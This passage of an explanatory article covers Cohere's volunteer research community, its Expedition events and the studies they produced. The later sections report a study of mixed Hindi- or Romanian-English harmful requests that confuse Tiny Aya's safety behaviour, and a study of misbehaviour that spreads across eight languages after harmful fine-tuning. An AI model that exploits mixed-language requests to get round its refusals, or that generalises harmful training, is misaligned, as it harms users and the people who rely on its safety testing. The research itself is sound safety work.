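This is a good answer for the dataset. Singh and colleagues report that volunteers mostly wanted to see their languages included, and open release serves that aim better than a small payment would have. The answer is weaker for models that the lab releases under its non-commercial licence, because Cohere can sell those and the volunteers can't. Open release also gives the most help to people who already have the processors to use what is released. Even so, the terms were much fairer than if Cohere had kept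 the data to itself.

### Smaller projects

Small teams give volunteers more of a say. Abdelrahman Zayed, a researcher in Canada, asked the community whether biased language models also have "biased thoughts", meaning bias in the reasoning steps they write out before answering. Zayed found three co-authors abroad for the resulting CoLM 2025 paper.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested five popular models for 11 kinds of bias, including gender, racial and physical-appearance bias. They measured the bias in each model's reasoning and in its final answers, and found that the correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. Even at 0.6, one would account for only about a third of the variation in the other, so a developer who checks only the reasoning could miss a biased answer.

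The project is a good example of how the community can bring together people who might never have met otherwise. But all four had ties to research or technology. Their email addresses on the paper belong to Emory University, an Indian Institute of Technology, Cairo University and Amazon.

Swati Rajwal, the first author, had already contributed data to a larger community project, *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models know about the regions where people speak a language, as well as the language itself. The lab and its community built it with Swiss institutions, including the university EPFL. The title page names ten main contributors and, separately, 46 people who supplied data, which gives credit more clearly and generously than a leaderboard does. Community members also worked on Kaleidoscope, a similar benchmark that adds images to exam questions.

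EPFL's language group hosts a successor to INCLUDE, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which has over 220,000 questions in 91 languages. The leading models still generally do worse on knowledge found mainly in local sources than on other kinds.

### Two members who went further

Anis joined after seeing a post by Hooker and expected to lose interest within days. He had never run a community, but he applied to lead the Asian group and taught himself to write to researchers he didn't know. The group has since hosted more than 80 guest talks. He also organised a study group around a New York University course on deep learning. The course made him realise he needed more mathematics, so he started a group for that too.

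Meanwhile, he joined the Data Provenance Initiative, which began at MIT and led to papers at two major conferences. He was also first author of a 2025 workshop paper, listing the lab as his affiliation. He now works as a deep learning engineer.

Irem Ergun, the member who later took a job at Cohere, now works on reinforcement learning, according to the company. She joined the community soon after the lab opened, and less than two years later, in February 2024, the Aya dataset paper listed her as a Cohere employee.

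Both accounts are believable, and they suggest that running activities and turning up regularly matter more than just being a member. But the lab and the company published them as success stories, so they don't show what usually happens. Anis and Ergun might have done well without the community, since people who volunteer for years tend to be unusually determined. To judge their own chances, newcomers would need to know how many of the people who joined in the same year went on to publish or find research work.

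## Expedition Aya and its successors

Expeditions are meant to help community members find a question, colleagues and a reason to finish. The lab called the first one, in 2024, an "open build challenge". Anyone could enter, with or without research experience, and teams chose their own questions about multilingual AI.

The first two Expeditions lasted about six weeks each, whereas a hackathon usually lasts a day or a weekend and ends with a working demo. The lab cared more about starting research than about finished products. The Expeditions had no syllabus, as a course would, and they didn't cover wages or equipment, as a funded project might.

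### From pitch to prize

Anyone with an idea could become a team captain by adding it to a shared sign-up sheet and starting a discussion on Discord. Captains also pitched at online meetings called Crew Connections, where people without a project could look for one. In its 2025 guide, Cohere advised captains to invite interested people to help draft a plan, then see who contributed. The captain picked a core team of five for their enthusiasm and mix of skills, and others could join an "extended crew". This way of choosing probably favours people with free evenings and good written English.

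Teams could then apply for API credits, and they reported to the lab's researchers every week. Cohere For AI said in 2024 that it would not provide computing power for training models, help with debugging, project ideas, or money beyond the credits and prizes.

At the closing ceremony in August 2024, each team gave a short talk and a panel chose five winners. One winning team built a chatbot about adapting to climate change, and another studied whether a model's political bias changes with the language, according to Plushcap's *Expedition Aya*, a summary of Cohere's post about the event. The other three prizes went to a multilingual dataset for testing reward models (models that score other models' answers), an index of linguistic quality, and Maya, a multilingual model that can also interpret images.

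The lab made the ending more competitive in 2025. Teams submitted ten slides, and judges secretly picked about half of the teams to give five-minute talks, according to Cohere Labs. Five of those teams won credits, from $5,000 for the gold prize to $1,000 for the "most promising" project. The gold prize was worth more than three times the rough average Catalyst Grant. About half the teams missed out on giving a public talk, which is one of the main things a beginner can get from the event, though having fewer talks probably made for a better show. All three judges worked for Cohere or its lab, so the prizes aren't an independent assessment of the research.

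### Three editions and some missing totals

The 2026 event, Expedition Tiny Aya, was shorter and had closer mentoring. Cohere Labs' *A Community That Met Me Halfway*, an account by Ankita Maity, one of the captains, describes a two-week sprint for which the lab selected 40 proposals. Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) presents 13 of the projects, each with a named mentor from Cohere. One mentor was Irem Ergun, the former community volunteer.

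| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 10 July to 28 August | Six weeks, ending in mid-May | Two weeks, after Tiny Aya's release in February |
| Participants | Over 176 | No figure found | No figure found |
| Teams | 28 | No figure found | 40 proposals selected |
| Main models | Aya 23, Aya 101 | Aya Vision, Aya Expanse, Aya 101, Command R and R+ | Tiny Aya |
| Research focus | Multilingual AI | Multilingual, multimodal and efficiency research | Multilingual AI, including safety and use on phones |
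| Guidance | Regular check-ins | Weekly group sessions with researchers | A Cohere mentor for each featured team |
| Prizes | Five | Five, worth $15,000 in credits | None found |

The lab doesn't say how many teams finished any of the three events. It reports that "each team" spoke at the 2024 ceremony, but not how many of the original 28 remained. For 2026, its article names 67 people on the 13 featured teams. The other 27 proposals may have failed, still be in progress, or have led to results the lab found less interesting.

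EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, was more open about a similar summer programme. It accepted 142 of more than 500 applicants, and 99 were still active at the end. Two of its 12 projects stopped after the first week. An Expedition that lets anyone in might well lose more people, which would be no disgrace, but publishing similar figures would give newcomers a better idea of what they were joining.

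### What a few weeks can yield

In 2024 the lab warned teams that it would offer no extended support after the closing event. Six weeks is enough to run an existing model on an existing test or put together a first dataset, but rarely enough to repeat the experiment on other models, have native speakers check the results and get a paper through peer review. The 2024 rules therefore ended support when promising projects most needed it. Cohere addressed this the following year by promising continued help on Discord and pointing teams to its research grants.

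Maity's team used the short event to test whether Tiny Aya understands what counts as polite in different countries or just reacts to surface clues. They used an existing set of questions about social norms and covered only three countries. The model sometimes changed its answer when they asked the same question in another language, though the changes went in both directions. It did better when they supplied the relevant local rule, but it often followed an official-sounding rule that didn't fit the situation.

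Two workshops at major conferences accepted the work. Maity still describes it as "an early signal", which seems right because it covers only one benchmark and three countries. She was already doing a doctorate on a closely related topic, which gave her team a head start that most beginners lack.

Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision* aims to add image understanding to Tiny Aya, following a training recipe that Maya's creators had used. Without access to the pictures, Tiny Aya answered 25.6% of a set of multiple-choice picture questions correctly, about the same as guessing. After the first stage of training, the new version reached 45.5%. That stage used only English, and the multilingual training, the project's main purpose, was still unfinished when the team reported these results.

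### From an Expedition to a conference

Ram Kadiyala captained a 2024 Expedition team that studied how to detect AI-written text. Jebish Purbey, who joined the community from Nepal and contributed to INCLUDE and Kaleidoscope, was on a different project. They liked each other's work and founded the ML Agents group, whose members prefer building and testing things to long literature reviews.

Many detectors only decide whether a person or a machine wrote a whole text, which is little use for an essay that a student drafted and a chatbot polished. In *Robust and Fine-Grained Detection of AI Generated Texts*, Kadiyala, Pullakhandam and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark which small parts of a text a machine probably wrote. They also built a dataset of over 2.4 million texts in 23 languages, most of them partly human and partly machine-written. They report that the detectors worked well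 on subjects and text generators missing from the training data, and on writing by non-native speakers.

The paper appeared in April 2025, nearly eight months after the Expedition ended. Kadiyala and Purbey consider it their strongest technical work from that period, but no conference or journal had yet accepted it when Cohere Labs published their story.

Their 2025 project went faster. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that take both images and text recognise some countries better than others. The team showed several large models photographs from Country211, an existing collection from around the world, and asked which country each came from. Some questions were open-ended and others were multiple-choice. The team also tried questions in several languages and versions meant to mislead the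 models.

Choosing a country from a list is usually easier for a model than naming one unaided, because it can rule out unlikely options. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of question the model answered.

Accuracy varied significantly between countries, which Kadiyala and colleagues attribute to the models' size and training data. This is plausible, but recognising a country is only a rough measure of cultural knowledge. A photograph of a hotel room may contain no cultural clue, and a model can recognise a famous temple without knowing how people behave inside it.

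The first version of this paper came out in May 2025, the month the Expedition closed. In December it appeared in the Findings of AACL, a volume for papers that the Asia-Pacific language technology conference accepted but did not include in its main programme. The team probably finished quickly because it tested existing models on existing photographs, whereas the detection team had to build a dataset and train models. The project also had more help than an ordinary Expedition team could expect, since one of the lab's researchers, Alejandro Salamanca, was a co-author.

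The group had two other papers accepted for the main programme of the same conference. Kadiyala then began planning an open-source language model for South Asian languages, with processors from the company Anyscale.

### Tiny Aya

The 2026 teams had a model that was much easier to experiment with. Cohere launched Tiny Aya on 17 February 2026, and it can run offline on an ordinary laptop (Mehta, 2026, *Cohere launches a family of open multilingual models*). It has 3.35 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Aya 101, and covers 70 languages. The lab released an untuned base model, a general version called Global, and three regional versions: Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific.

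Tiny Aya is a small model, but its main training run used 256 Nvidia H100 processors (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026). Training it to follow instructions then took 16 of them less than a day for each version. A volunteer team could conceivably rent enough computing for the second stage, but not for the first.

Tiny Aya's main strength is that its quality varies less between languages than that of similar-sized rivals. It translated better than Google's Gemma 3 4B in 46 of 55 languages. It scored 39.2% on school mathematics problems in African languages, against 17.6% for Gemma. It did less well on factual knowledge. On INCLUDE, the test of regional knowledge that community members helped build, it scored 45.1%, behind four of the five rivals that Salamanca and colleagues tested.

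Mehta wrote that anyone could use and modify the models, but the licence in Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* permits only non-commercial use.

### When confusion looks like safety

Many multilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, but most safety tests use one language at a time. A team led by Tanav Singh Bajaj, a master's student at the University of British Columbia, therefore examined how Tiny Aya handles harmful requests that mix two languages.

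According to Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, the team wrote new requests based on recent news, in seven categories that included fraud, privacy abuse and hate speech. The requests combined English with either Hindi or Romanian, and native or near-native speakers checked them. A language model then sorted Tiny Aya's answers. The team had planned to label each answer as harmful or not, but added a third label, "confused", because many answers fitted neither label well. Tiny Aya sometimes replied in the wrong language, translated the request instead of answering it, or produced nonsense.

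A test with only two labels would have rated the Global version 96% safe, but the model refused only 66% of the requests. It gave confused answers to another 30% because it failed to understand them. After the team trained models further on harmful English examples, the share of confused answers rose to about 44% or 45%.

The 96% figure isn't exactly wrong, because a confused answer doesn't help anyone do harm. But it may not hold for a better model, which will understand more of these requests and then either refuse or comply. The team can't yet predict which. Salamanca and colleagues report that 91.1% of Tiny Aya's answers were safe on MultiJail, a public test in ten languages. The two results can't be compared directly because MultiJail doesn't mix languages, but it would be useful to know how many of those safe answers were real refusals.

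These findings are preliminary. They cover one family of models and two language pairs, and Bajaj doesn't give the number of requests behind the percentages. The team wanted to test several families but had to find computing time wherever it could. The idea that mixed languages interfere with the model's internal signal for refusing is still a hypothesis.

### Bad behaviour that crosses languages

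Another team studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on subjects the examples didn't cover. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a paper listed by the conference ICML in 2026, examines whether the bad behaviour also spreads to other languages.

The team trained Tiny Aya models on harmful English text, then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The bad behaviour appeared in all eight languages, but more strongly in some than others.

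To look for an explanation, the team examined the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They found what appears to be a shared "direction", a pattern of change in those numbers that accompanies misbehaviour in different languages. Transfer was strongest in the languages whose internal patterns overlapped most with this direction. One would expect this if the shared pattern caused the transfer, but the overlap doesn't prove that it did. Cohere Labs says only that such directions "may generalize between languages".

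If the result holds for larger models, a company that adapts a model with English data can't assume that any harm will stay in English. It would have to repeat its safety tests in every language its customers use, which is expensive. Testing one extra language wouldn't be enough, because the transfer is uneven.

### Looking inside the model

A third team tried to find out how one small model stores so many languages. Farseen Shaikh, an independent researcher, and two teammates used sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's internal numbers into a list of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. One feature the team found responds to Thai script, and another to German pronouns and particles.

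Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes autoencoders with 16,384 features each, one for the Global version and one for each regional version. The team ran about 1,000 sentences in each of 61 languages through them. In the Global version, about 76% of the features were active across many languages and scripts. Around 6% were specific to a single script and only 1.4% to a single language.

The team had expected most features to be shared. Using the same technique on an older Aya model, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues had already found that many languages share features for grammatical ideas such as number and tense (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025). Shared features would also be an obvious way for bad behaviour to spread from English to other languages, though Shaikh's team didn't test for that.

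More surprisingly, the number of active features varied widely between languages. An average token (a word or part of one) activated about 645 features in Irish, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. Even without Irish and Welsh, the two extreme cases, the highest figure was about 2.4 times the lowest. The team doesn't know why, and found no evidence that the model performs worse in languages with fewer active features.

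Irish activates so many features that it also skewed the team's first count, accounting for 752 of the 941 features that seemed to belong to one language. After the team corrected for this, only 226 such features remained, 93 of them Irish. The study covers only one of the model's 36 layers, and the autoencoders' training data left out six African languages, so the study provides little evidence about the region where Tiny Aya did best against its rivals.

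The team also tested whether the features could be used to detect bad answers. When they asked Tiny Aya in Thai about Ayutthaya, Thailand's former royal capital, it generated a description in perfect Thai of an Indian television actress born in Kolkata. Across 30 answers, the Thai features were about as active in the bad ones as in the good ones. The features seem to track the language of the output but not its accuracy. The sample is large enough to rule out a strong link between feature activity and answer quality, but not a weak one.
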